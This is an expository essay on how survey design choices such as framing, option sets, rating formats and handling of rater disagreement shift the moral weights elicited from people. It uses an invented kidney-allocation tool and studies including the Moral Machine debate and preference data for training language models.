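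The reference point matters because people respond differently to gains and losses. The standard demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first program.

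A shift of 50 percentage points in people's willingness to gamble is very large, but the kidney tool's questions involve no gambles. Describing B as losing 6 years without the transplant, instead of gaining 6 with it, would change the weights for a different reason. If losses count for more than equal gains, describing both patients' life-years as losses makes life-years count for more relative to waiting. Suppose a respondent's exchange rate is 0.60 when the survey describes gains, and losses count 1.25 times as much. The rate becomes 0.75 and A overtakes B. The 0.60 and 1.25 are invented, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiment doesn't indicate what the multiplier would be for organ allocation.

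### Choosing and matching

A designer can learn an exchange rate by asking which of two options people prefer, or by leaving one number blank and asking what value would make the options equally good. These methods are called choice and matching. If respondents had one stable exchange rate, both would give the same result.

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) reported large disagreements between the preferences people showed when choosing between two options and those they showed when filling in a missing value. In one problem, people compared two road safety programs. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 traffic deaths a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When asked to choose, 67% took the program with fewer deaths. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the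 programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their figures implied a preference for the program with fewer deaths.

The programs differ by 70 deaths and $43 million, so someone who is indifferent between them values preventing a death at about $614,000. Two thirds of those who chose behaved as if preventing a death was worth more than that, and nearly all of those who matched behaved as if it was worth less. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained this by saying that the more important attribute gets more weight in a choice than in matching. People making a choice can pick the option that is better on the more important attribute, but that doesn't help someone who has to fill in a number.

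For a matching question, the kidney tool's designers could ask how many years of life patient A would have to gain to have the same claim as patient B. B has waited 6 years longer, so a respondent with an exchange rate of 0.75 should answer 6 + 6/0.75 = 14. A actually gains 15, so this respondent puts A first. An answer of 17 would imply a rate of 6/11, or about 0.55, and B would come first. If life-years are the more prominent attribute, choices should favor A more often than matching does, based on the road safety result. But someone who thinks of an organ list as a queue might reasonably see waiting as more prominent.

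### Ratings and rankings

People who train language models collect judgments in formats that differ in a similar way. A rating scores one response by itself, and a ranking picks the better of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the formats using a small language model's responses to users' instructions. People rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, judged pairs of them, with ties allowed. The researchers turned the ratings into rankings by treating the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table shows how often each combination occurred in 500 human comparisons.

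| | Ranking: tie | Ranking: first response better | Ranking: second response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First response rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second response rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings agreed in 40.6% of comparisons, so Bansal and colleagues say the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. In most of those disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time, and they produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all comparisons. Some ties come from the rating scale. People gave many responses the top score of 7, and a person who gives two responses a 7 may still prefer one of them.

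People also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the two formats score about 63% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so a rating and a ranking agree about as well as one person's ranking agrees with other people's. At least some of the ratings and rankings seem to have come from different people. If so, ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the apparent effect of format.

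For value weights, it matters more whether the format changes which qualities count. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but cared more about accuracy when they compared pairs. In one of their examples, however, the people who compared responses preferred one because it was dense, while the people who rated it marked it down for the same reason. The qualities probably do carry different weight in the two formats, at least sometimes, but it isn't settled which qualities count more in which format.

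The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues made two improved versions of a model, one trained on ratings and one trained on rankings, and had people compare both with a reference model on 553 instructions. The training feedback came from another language model. When people judged pairs, the version trained on rankings had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the version trained on ratings had one 5.3 points higher. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each format favors the version trained on it. The evidence is convincing only for pairwise judgments, because the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within sampling error for 553 instructions.

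Newer comparisons show more agreement. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores that experts gave directly had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's pairwise comparisons. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 83% of randomly chosen pairs would be in the same order in both. Many random pairs are easy to order because one item is far above the other, but Bansal and colleagues found that the formats gave conflicting results mainly for responses of similar quality. Patients A and B are also close, so a high overall correlation wouldn't guarantee that the same patient comes first in both formats.

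*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, describes another problem with ratings: people use the scale differently. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise judgments avoid this problem and brought individuals closer to the consensus, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. But annotators still differed in how they used ties, since some never declared one and one did so in more than a quarter of cases. Better agreement makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't show that pairwise judgments give each consideration the right weight.

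### The option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray tested what happens to the Moral Machine's results when people can answer that a self-driving car should not discriminate. Their quasi-representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom included 2,352 participants after they dropped 647 people who failed attention checks. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to questions with two answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

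When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Fitting weights to these answers would give very different results for the two versions. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two-answer version gives women a score about 7 times that of men (0.877/0.123). In the three-answer version, counting each "equal" answer as half a choice for each side puts the ratio between 0.96 and 1.04, whichever side the remaining 2.1% chose. Dropping the "equal" answers instead would mean estimating the weight on gender from about 26 people's answers. Designers therefore have to consider the option set and the method of analysis together.

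Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so even a respondent with only a faint preference for saving women had nothing else to base a choice on. The 87.7% therefore doesn't measure how strong the preference was. In the Moral Machine, which varied nine factors at once, the preference for saving women was weak. A large majority on a single attribute is compatible with a small weight, which is another reason the choice of attributes matters.

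In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method of measurement can affect the results, but objected to the wording of the third answer, which, unlike the first two, doesn't mention killing. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract fewer votes.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that the new wording had lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. However, the drop may not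 be due to the wording alone, because the second study used a convenience sample from a different online panel and nobody was randomly assigned to a wording.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only structural features, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. That supports Bigman and Gray's view that people reject discrimination, but someone who thought age should count and gender shouldn't had to accept both or neither.

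Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could volunteer to set nine sliders, one for each factor, where the middle position meant that the factor should not count. For eight of the nine factors, the sliders roughly matched the earlier choices, with four preferences strong both times and four weak both times. The exception was social status, where people's choices had favored high-status characters but the most common slider setting was equality.

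| Factor | Forced choices in the Moral Machine | Sliders | Bigman and Gray's three-answer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for saving more | Strong | Equality not the most common answer |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Strong | About 80% chose equality |
| Crossing legally | Strong preference for the lawful | Strong | Equality most common, but 53.1% favored the lawful after rewording |
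| Social status | Preference for high status | Equality most common | Equality most common |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | Equality most common | 97.9% chose equality |

Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices, not in the middle. This made those choices the reference point for the slider answers, and probably made the two agree more than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues checked this by looking only at people who had moved a given slider, and found similar results. But a slider moved only a little is still near its starting point, so the check doesn't fully rule out this effect.

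Age is the most informative case. Visitors to the Moral Machine could use the sliders to say that age shouldn't count, but most didn't, while about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose that option when it was written out in words. Possible explanations include the wording, the slider's starting point, the 13 forced choices that visitors had just made, and differences between people who play with a website and people who answer a paid survey. Awad and colleagues allow that people may have one stable set of preferences that the methods elicit differently, or several inconsistent ones. Neither possibility settles whether any of the answers is a mistake. A designer would get a large weight for age from the Moral Machine and one close to zero from the three-answer survey, and the choice between them would change how a car behaved.

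The kidney tool's designers should also notice that a third answer can have two meanings. A respondent who answers "too close to call", as in the heart survey, has a weight near the switching point. A respondent who answers that both patients deserve equal treatment could instead mean that the attributes shouldn't decide the matter, and that the hospital should perhaps draw lots. Counting the second answer as half a choice for each patient would treat a rejection of the weights as evidence for a weight near 4/7.

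### Design choices inside a trained model

The studies so far examine only people's answers. In their 2026 conference paper *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues also trained language models on the answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. They then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in a pair. A separate language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time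 on a sample of 50 responses.

| Choice | Version | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points, without neutral answers | −0.198 |
| Disagreement between raters | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater per response | −0.146 |
| | Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

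These differences are large compared with the effect of whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, whereas keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084. A developer who recruited a balanced group of raters and then took a majority vote might lose more from the vote than they gained from the balance.

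None of this shows what would have happened if people had answered on a different scale. According to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2025), the researchers made the three-point and two-point scales by converting the five-point answers, so nobody saw a two-point question. Ali and colleagues varied the method of analysis and held the elicitation design fixed, as Simonsohn and colleagues did with the hurricane records. People who had to answer yes or no might have thought about toxicity differently, and the extended version recommends collecting such ratings directly.

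The rules for handling disagreement gave different results partly because they leave different amounts of data. The raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the rule that required full agreement kept only about 260 of the 1,761, and unsurprisingly the models learned little from them. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging the ratings worked much better than taking one rater's answer, even though both leave one rating per response.

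Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model reflects the raters' values more accurately. If half the raters thought a response acceptable, a model that avoided all such responses would score well on toxicity but misrepresent those raters. The experiment is good evidence that choices about how to handle raters' answers change what a system does, but it doesn't show which choice is right. The training method matters at least as much. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, while an alternative method using the same ratings lowered it by 0.020.

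### Wordings that made little difference

Some design changes have little effect, and these cases are as relevant to the premise as those with large effects. In a survey from a 2022 AI safety research program, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked Americans whether they would accept the outcome of procedures for resolving moral disagreements, such as democracy or debate. Their earlier survey of 1,000 people had found high agreement, and they wanted to know whether the wording explained it. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. One kept the original answer options, one reversed the order of agreement and disagreement, and one asked how good the outcome would be. The answers barely differed across the versions.

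Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that their findings are robust, which seems right, but they report no effect sizes in their text. If the follow-up also had about 1,000 respondents, each wording had about 330, and the share who agree could differ by up to about 8 percentage points between two wordings by chance alone. A real effect of that size could therefore go unnoticed. That would be a minor concern for most opinion research, but in the invented kidney example a shift of 7 points is enough to make A and B equal.

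In the same survey, agreement did fall when the question specified that a procedure would reach the opposite of the participant's view on abortion, and when the decision-makers had different political or moral beliefs. It fell a lot when benevolent AI systems replaced benevolent humans. Telling participants to answer truthfully had no noticeable effect. Most of the changes that lowered agreement altered what the question was about, and a person with stable values could answer the new question differently. A multiverse analysis that treated these changes as alternative wordings of the same question would exaggerate the design effect.

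Translation is a bigger change of wording, and there too the differences were small. Ali and colleagues ran their survey in English and German, with machine-translated responses that a native speaker had checked. After accounting for age, gender, politics and ethnicity, living in Germany had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, with odds ratios between 0.86 and 1.08. This comparison can't separate the effects of language and country, which could have cancelled out, though it would be odd for that to happen on all five ratings.

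Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group can also count as a null result. Their questions were simpler than the Moral Machine's, covered one feature at a time and went to a different sample, yet the preferences closely matched the worldwide pattern. Many changes of design seem to leave the majority's preferred side unchanged, but the size of the preference is less stable, and a weight depends on both.

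### What the evidence covers

In moral settings, the evidence that design changes the weights is strongest for the option set. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to different option sets and asked how machines should treat people, and the most common answer changed for most features. Results from sliders add some doubt about age, but they also support the finding that forced choices can give social status a weight that people don't want it to have. There is also good evidence from AI training that how designers handle disagreement between raters changes a system's behavior, although this is a choice of analysis that they can vary without collecting new answers.

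Evidence on ratings and rankings also comes from AI settings, but it is weaker than the 60% figure suggests because different people using the same format disagree about as much. The effect of wording depends on what changes. Reordering the answers or relabeling the scale had little effect in Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's survey, while mentioning death in one answer but not another may have moved opinion by 16 points or more.

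The evidence for the effects of splitting attributes and changing ranges comes from laboratory tasks in decision analysis. These effects probably occur in organ allocation too, because they seem to come from how people handle lists and scales in general, but their size there is uncertain. Gain and loss framing and the gap between choice and matching are also laboratory findings, though the problems used to demonstrate them involve deaths. The road safety problem is the closest of these experiments to the kidney tool, because it yields an exchange rate between two goods, and which side of that rate most people fall on depends on the method.

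The first premise is therefore well supported for some design choices and only plausible for others. A team that could vary only one element of the kidney survey would have the best reason to vary the answers respondents can give.

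## Collecting answers under many designs, and what it costs

The kidney tool's analysts can change the exclusions and the statistical model after a survey is over, but each elicitation design needs its own answers. Analysts can discard detail later, as Ali and colleagues did when they merged a five-point scale into a two-point one, but they can't add it. If the survey showed waiting time as two attributes, they also can't tell how respondents would have answered had they seen only one. The answers for each design have to come from surveys that others have already run or from new ones.

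### Reusing existing studies

Harder (2020), in *The Multiverse of Methods*, took the cheaper approach of using real data sets from studies that had collected their data differently. These data sets formed the branches of the multiverse, rather than different ways of processing one data set. Her example covers 19 studies of decisions to shoot.

In the usual task, participants see pictures of Black and White men, each holding a gun or a harmless object. They must quickly press one key to shoot or another to hold fire. The experiments in Harder's dissertation, *Modeling Decision Processes in the Use of Lethal Force* (2020), allowed 630 milliseconds. Researchers have typically found that participants shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, and shoot armed Black men faster than armed White men.

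Harder ran all 19 studies through the same set of statistical models. The models differed in how they accounted for some participants making more mistakes than others and some of the pictured men being easier to judge than others. Four ways of handling the participants and three of handling the pictures make 12 models, and analysis of variance, an older method, made a thirteenth for errors. That comes to 19 × 13 = 247 analyses of errors and 19 × 12 = 228 of reaction times. According to a comment in the code in Harder's supplemental material, the whole set took about five hours to run. The studies had 2,174 participants in total, between 38 and 300 each, so collecting the data took nearly all the effort.

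Only some of the studies' results held up under the stricter models. Harder concluded that most of the studies used pictures of too few different men for the strictest models. She also found that studies with longer response times tended to show the bias in how fast people reacted rather than in their errors.

The supplement's grid of coefficients suggests that the choice of study mattered more than the choice of model. For errors, the regression coefficients ranged from about −0.25 in one study to about 0.11 in another (a negative number means bias in the expected direction), while those from different models of the same study were mostly within 0.05 of each other. But a study of 100 people has a lot of sampling error, which could account for much of the variation between studies.

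Harder's method is also weak at showing which choice matters. Labs that allow more time to respond may also recruit different people or use different pictures, and nobody assigns participants to labs at random. Longer time limits may therefore be correlated with a certain kind of result without causing it. The method is limited, too, to the combinations of choices that somebody happened to run.

A small version is already possible for the kidney tool. In the more complicated of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues described patients by several attributes, including years of life gained and years on the waiting list. So did Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Each study could supply an exchange rate between years of life gained and years spent waiting. If the two rates disagreed, it would be hard to say why, because the studies differed in several ways: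 Boerstler's survey showed five attributes and Keswani's showed eight, one mentioned elderly dependents and the other children, and the researchers recruited participants through different companies.

Harder's finding about pictures also applies to patients. If a survey asks a thousand people about the same six pairs of patients, it measures opinion on those six pairs very precisely, but opinion on other pairs still has to be guessed. Both kidney studies avoided this problem by drawing most of their pairs at random.

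### Random assignment and many teams

If designers can afford new surveys, they can assign respondents to designs at random, as Bigman and Gray did with two option sets, so that differences between respondents aren't mistaken for differences between designs. Designers can also vary several elements at once by crossing them, using every combination of wording, reference point and option set.

Crossed versions still include only the variations that one team thought of. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues avoided this limit by having fifteen teams independently design studies of the same five research questions, some of them about moral judgment. They randomly assigned more than 15,000 people, in two samples, to one version of each study. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions.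 In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues did something similar for a single question, dividing 18,123 people among 45 designs, or about 400 per design.

Value weights would probably not reverse so dramatically. An effect near zero changes sign easily, but hardly any survey will find that people want years of life to count against a patient. For the kidney tool, a smaller difference would be enough to matter, such as a weight of 0.60 in one team's survey and 0.54 in another's.

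The drawback is that the teams' versions differ in many ways at once, so the organizers can see how much the result varies but can't tell which choices caused the variation. Even a full record of the choices may not help much. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams analyze the same data and tried to catalog every decision, yet they could explain less than 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. A designer who wants to repair a survey is therefore better off testing every combination of a few named choices. Using several independent teams makes more sense for a hospital that wants to know how different its weights would have been if it had hired someone else.

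### How many people it takes

Suppose people's life-years weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, an invented figure close to the 0.17 that Zilberstein and colleagues found for life-years in their heart survey. The standard error of an average is roughly how far a sample's average tends to fall from the average of everyone who could have answered. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with 100 people it is 0.15/10 = 0.015. An average weight of 0.60 is 0.029 above the switching point of 4/7, or about two standard errors, so 100 people are just enough to be fairly sure that patient A comes first.

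If every design has to meet that standard, the number of people needed doubles with each added choice between two options. Four such choices make 16 designs, which need 1,600 people, and six make 64 designs, which need 6,400.

But designers often care more about how much each choice matters, and they can use every person's answers to estimate the effect of every choice. In a balanced plan with 1,600 people, 800 see gains and 800 see losses. Within each half, 400 are allowed to answer that the patients are tied and 400 are not, and 400 see months and 400 see years, so the other choices cancel out of the comparison. The standard error of the difference between gains and losses is √(0.15²/800 + 0.15²/800) = 0.0075. The same 1,600 people also divide evenly between ties and no ties, and between months and years, so the average effect of each choice has this standard error however many choices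 the plan crosses. Running a separate experiment for each of six choices would require 9,600 people for the same precision.

An effect of 0.029 would then be statistically significant about 97% of the time. Interactions, the amounts by which one choice's effect depends on another choice, are harder to measure. If describing losses raised the life-years weight by 0.05 when the survey allows no ties and by 0.01 when it allows them, the interaction would be 0.04. Each of those two effects is estimated from half the people, so the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of an effect estimated from everyone.

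| Plan (invented) | People per design | Standard error: one design's average weight | Standard error: one choice's average effect | Standard error: interaction of two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 designs, 1,600 people | 100 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| 64 designs, 1,600 people | 25 | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| 64 designs, 6,400 people | 100 | 0.015 | 0.00375 | 0.0075 |

So 1,600 people are enough to find out which of six choices matter, but only 25 people answer under each design, which is too few for any single design's weight to reliably decide between A and B.

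Collecting answers from members of the public under many designs is not very expensive. Keswani and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took 8.5 seconds on average for each pair they saw repeatedly, so 60 pairs would take about nine minutes. If instructions bring that to 15 minutes, each person costs $3 at $12 an hour, so 1,600 people cost $4,800 and 6,400 cost $19,200, before the recruitment company's fees. The hospital could probably afford that for a tool that decides who gets an organ.

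### What a fraction of the plan gives up

Writing 64 versions of a survey, and checking each one with doctors, may be a bigger obstacle than paying respondents. A fractional factorial plan uses only some of the combinations, selected so that each option appears equally often with every option of the other design choices. This reduces the number of versions needed but not the number of respondents, because the precision of an average effect depends on how many people answer.

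Running only some of the designs makes some interactions impossible to tell apart from the effects of single choices. The kidney tool's small multiverse crosses three choices (months or years, gains or losses, ties or no ties), which gives eight designs. The table shows four of these designs that together meet the balance condition, with invented weights.

| Unit of waiting time | Patient B | Ties | Life-years weight (invented) |
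|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Gains 6 years | Allowed | 0.60 |
| Months | Loses 6 years | Allowed | 0.60 |
| Years | Loses 6 years | Not allowed | 0.54 |
| Months | Gains 6 years | Not allowed | 0.54 |

The half plan can't separate the effect of allowing ties from the effect of pairing years with gains or months with losses, because it allows ties in exactly the designs with those pairings. The average weight is 0.60 with ties and 0.54 without, which could mean that allowing ties gives the kidney to A. But the four rows would be the same if ties had no effect and the weight were 0.60 for those pairings and 0.54 otherwise. In that case, the four missing designs would give 0.60 twice without ties and 0.54 twice with them, and across all eight designs the average would be 0.57 both with and without ties.

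Larger plans lose less. For six choices, a well-selected quarter of the 64 designs leaves 16, and it keeps each choice's average effect separate from every interaction between two choices. The 15 interactions between two choices still run together in seven groups. A designer would notice a large one but might not know which pair of choices produced it. (Average effects also run together with interactions among three or more choices, which designers usually assume to be small.)

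Some interactions between design choices are certain in advance. For example, the wording of the answer that both patients deserve equal treatment can matter only if the survey offers that answer. Where designers expect the effect of one choice to depend on another, they should run every combination of those two choices and fewer combinations of the others.

### People who change their answers

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. This response instability is easy to mistake for a design effect. Boerstler and colleagues measured it over the ten sessions of their kidney study, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. Only the patients' sides and the order of the attributes changed between repeats.

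For each pair, the researchers counted how often a person's answer differed from the one they gave most often. This happened about 10 to 18% of the time on average for controversial pairs, and about 1% of the time or less for pairs with an obvious answer.

Two answers from the same person differ more often than that. If someone gives their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On one controversial pair in the second study, people gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. At those rates, two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time. So if a designer asks people about that pair under two wordings and a fifth of them switch patients, the wording may have had no effect.

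Close calls seem to explain the changed answers better than carelessness or the number of differences between the patients. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, answers to the hard pairs were less stable the closer the two patients' scores were (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). Carelessness seems an unlikely cause because, on the same pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences didn't explain much, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, just as the three hard ones did, and people gave their usual answer to it 99% of the time. People tend to waver on pairs like the invented patients A and B, whose scores are only 0.03 apart, but such pairs also give the most information about where someone's weight lies.

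Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, for two reasons. First, 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely, so even models of an imaginary respondent who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Second, the models used to compare different people were more accurate because they used all of a person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves used one session each.

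Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight attributes and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People departed from their usual choice on repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pairs had more trade-offs. To find out whether such changes were noise or changes of mind, the researchers tracked each person's estimated weights across sessions. People with steady answers came to rely on fewer attributes, and may have been getting tired or have worked out what they cared about. People whose answers and weights both kept changing continued to use many attributes. One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest group.

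Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow genuine changes in someone's moral views and ignore the effects of fatigue. They conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and would need to learn people's reasons. Such changes are a more immediate problem for a designer comparing surveys. If everyone sees the gains version first and the losses version a week later, and people simplify their thinking in between, the shift in their answers will look like an effect of describing losses.

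### Asking the same thing twice

Separating a design effect from drift over time requires some people to answer the same version twice. Suppose the hospital randomly divides respondents into four groups.

| First session | Second session | Change in average life-years weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gains | +0.02 |
| Losses | Losses | +0.02 |
| Gains | Losses | +0.05 |
| Losses | Gains | −0.01 |

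Weights rise by 0.02 even when the survey stays the same, so describing losses adds only 0.03. A hospital that had run only the third group would have estimated the effect at 0.05. The groups that see the same version twice also show how often individuals choose a different patient the second time. If 20% of them switch, and 30% switch when the wording changes, the wording can account for only the extra 10 percentage points.

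Asking the same people under both versions requires far fewer participants, because differences between people cancel out in the comparison. If individual weights in the two sessions have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), 160 people who answer both versions are enough to estimate the effect of one design choice with a standard error of 0.0075. Randomly assigning each person to one version would require 1,600 people for the same standard error.

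Memories of the first version can undermine this saving. Someone who has just thought of patient B as losing 6 years may still do so when the next version calls it a gain. Others will notice that the patients look familiar and repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Both make the design effect look smaller than it is, and reversing the order for half the respondents doesn't help, because the second set of answers moves toward the first in either order. Leaving a few days between sessions and changing the screen layout might reduce the problem. The hospital can also check for it by comparing the groups' first sessions, when nobody had seen another version. If losses and gains differ by 0.05 in those sessions but by only 0.03 among people who switched versions, carry-over is a likely reason.

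Only some respondents need to answer twice. If individual weights correlated at 0.8 between two sessions with an identical survey, instability would account for a fifth of their variance and real differences between people for the rest. Repeating the survey for everyone would then cut the variance of the average weight by only 10%, whereas recruiting twice as many people would halve it. Having 200 people answer twice would be enough to measure the drift with a standard error of about 0.007.

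### Fatigue and small groups

Long studies lose many of their respondents. Boerstler and colleagues asked each person for 600 answers and got them from 17 of 30 people in the first study and 29 of 82 in the second. Of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. People who stay to the end may be more conscientious or have firmer views than the rest, which would make people's answers look more stable than they are. Two sessions per person are therefore safer than ten, even if each person then sees only two designs.

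Effects are harder to detect in small groups. The hospital may want weights from its transplant doctors, and there may be only 40 of them (again an invented number). If it randomly assigns 20 to each of two versions, the standard error of the difference is 0.15 × √(2/20) = 0.047, which is larger than the distance between 0.60 and the switching point. If all 40 answer both versions, and the correlation is again 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.015. That is just small enough to detect an effect of 0.03 for a single choice, provided carry-over is small and nobody drops out. Testing each further choice takes more of the doctors' time. Patients on the waiting list may be too ill to answer the same 60 questions twice.

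A cheaper plan is to test all the choices on the public and then try only the most influential one on the doctors. This assumes that wording that sways the public also sways doctors, and nobody knows whether it does. Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors' and kidney patients' answers might be more or less stable than those of the participants they studied, and unstable for different reasons. The test on the doctors would check the assumption for only one choice, so it would miss any other choice that has a large effect on doctors but none on the public.

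## Which designs count as reasonable, and who decides

Before the hospital can test the kidney tool's design choices on anyone, somebody has to list the options. Varying a choice is informative only if no option is clearly the best, which was the second premise of the argument for reporting many designs. Simonsohn and colleagues' three criteria for a specification leave a lot of room for disagreement about whether one option is clearly the best.

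### Equivalent, better or uncertain

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort analysts' decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, the analyst has good reason to treat the options as equivalent because they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. Linde and colleagues give an example from their study of news about China, where an analyst could keep every outlet or only those with more than 1,000 articles. In a Type N decision, some options are better than others, and the analyst can say why. In a Type U decision, the analyst doesn't know whether the options are equivalent, or suspects that they aren't but can't tell which is better.

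Only Type E options belong together in one multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad would usually drop the worse options in a Type N decision. For a Type U decision, they recommend analyzing the options separately and treating the results as exploratory.

Mistaking Type N decisions for Type E quickly fills a multiverse with unjustified analyses. If there are five choices with two options each, and only one option per choice is justified, then only one of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations is justified, or about 3%. With three options each, it is one in 243, or 0.4%. The median of such a multiverse mostly reflects the unjustified analyses.

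Del Giudice and Gangestad use simulated data on 300 people to show how unjustified specifications can distort a multiverse analysis. In these data, inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which makes 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, which would suggest that inflammation has practically no effect. Many of the specifications controlled for fatigue, which in these data was a consequence of both inflammation and depression, and those tended to give negative estimates. After discarding every option they couldn't justify, Del Giudice and Gangestad had 12 specifications left, in two sets of six that differ in what they assume about fatigue, a Type U decision. They acknowledge that some readers will find six specifications too few to be convincing, but the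 other 99% had been included without anyone checking whether they made sense.

A single bad design option can change who gets the kidney in the example. Suppose eight neutral designs all give a life-years weight of 0.60, and the designers add a version of each with a leading question that lowers the weight to 0.50 (all numbers invented). The mean and the median of the 16 weights are both 0.55. At that weight the kidney goes to patient B, although it goes to patient A under every neutral design.

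### Sorting the kidney tool's choices

The table sorts five choices that the kidney tool's designers might face. The classifications are judgments, and some are easy to dispute.

| Choice | Options | Type | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of attributes | Life-years first, or waiting first | E | Randomize for each respondent |
| Unit of waiting time | Months, or years | Probably E | Keep both in one set |
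| Question | Neutral, or leading | N | Drop the leading version |
| Answer that both patients deserve equal treatment | Offered, or not | U, unless hospital policy settles it | Report separately |
| Life-years | Described as a gain, or as a loss | U | Report separately |

These choices make 32 combinations. Randomizing the order within every design halves that to 16, and dropping the leading question leaves 8. The two Type U choices divide the 8 designs into four pairs, and the designs in each pair differ only in whether waiting time appears in months or years.

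The leading question is the easiest case to judge. Answers to "Isn't it only fair that patient B, who has waited so long, should get the kidney?" partly measure how willing respondents are to agree with whoever wrote the question. No one who wanted to know their views would choose this wording over a neutral one.

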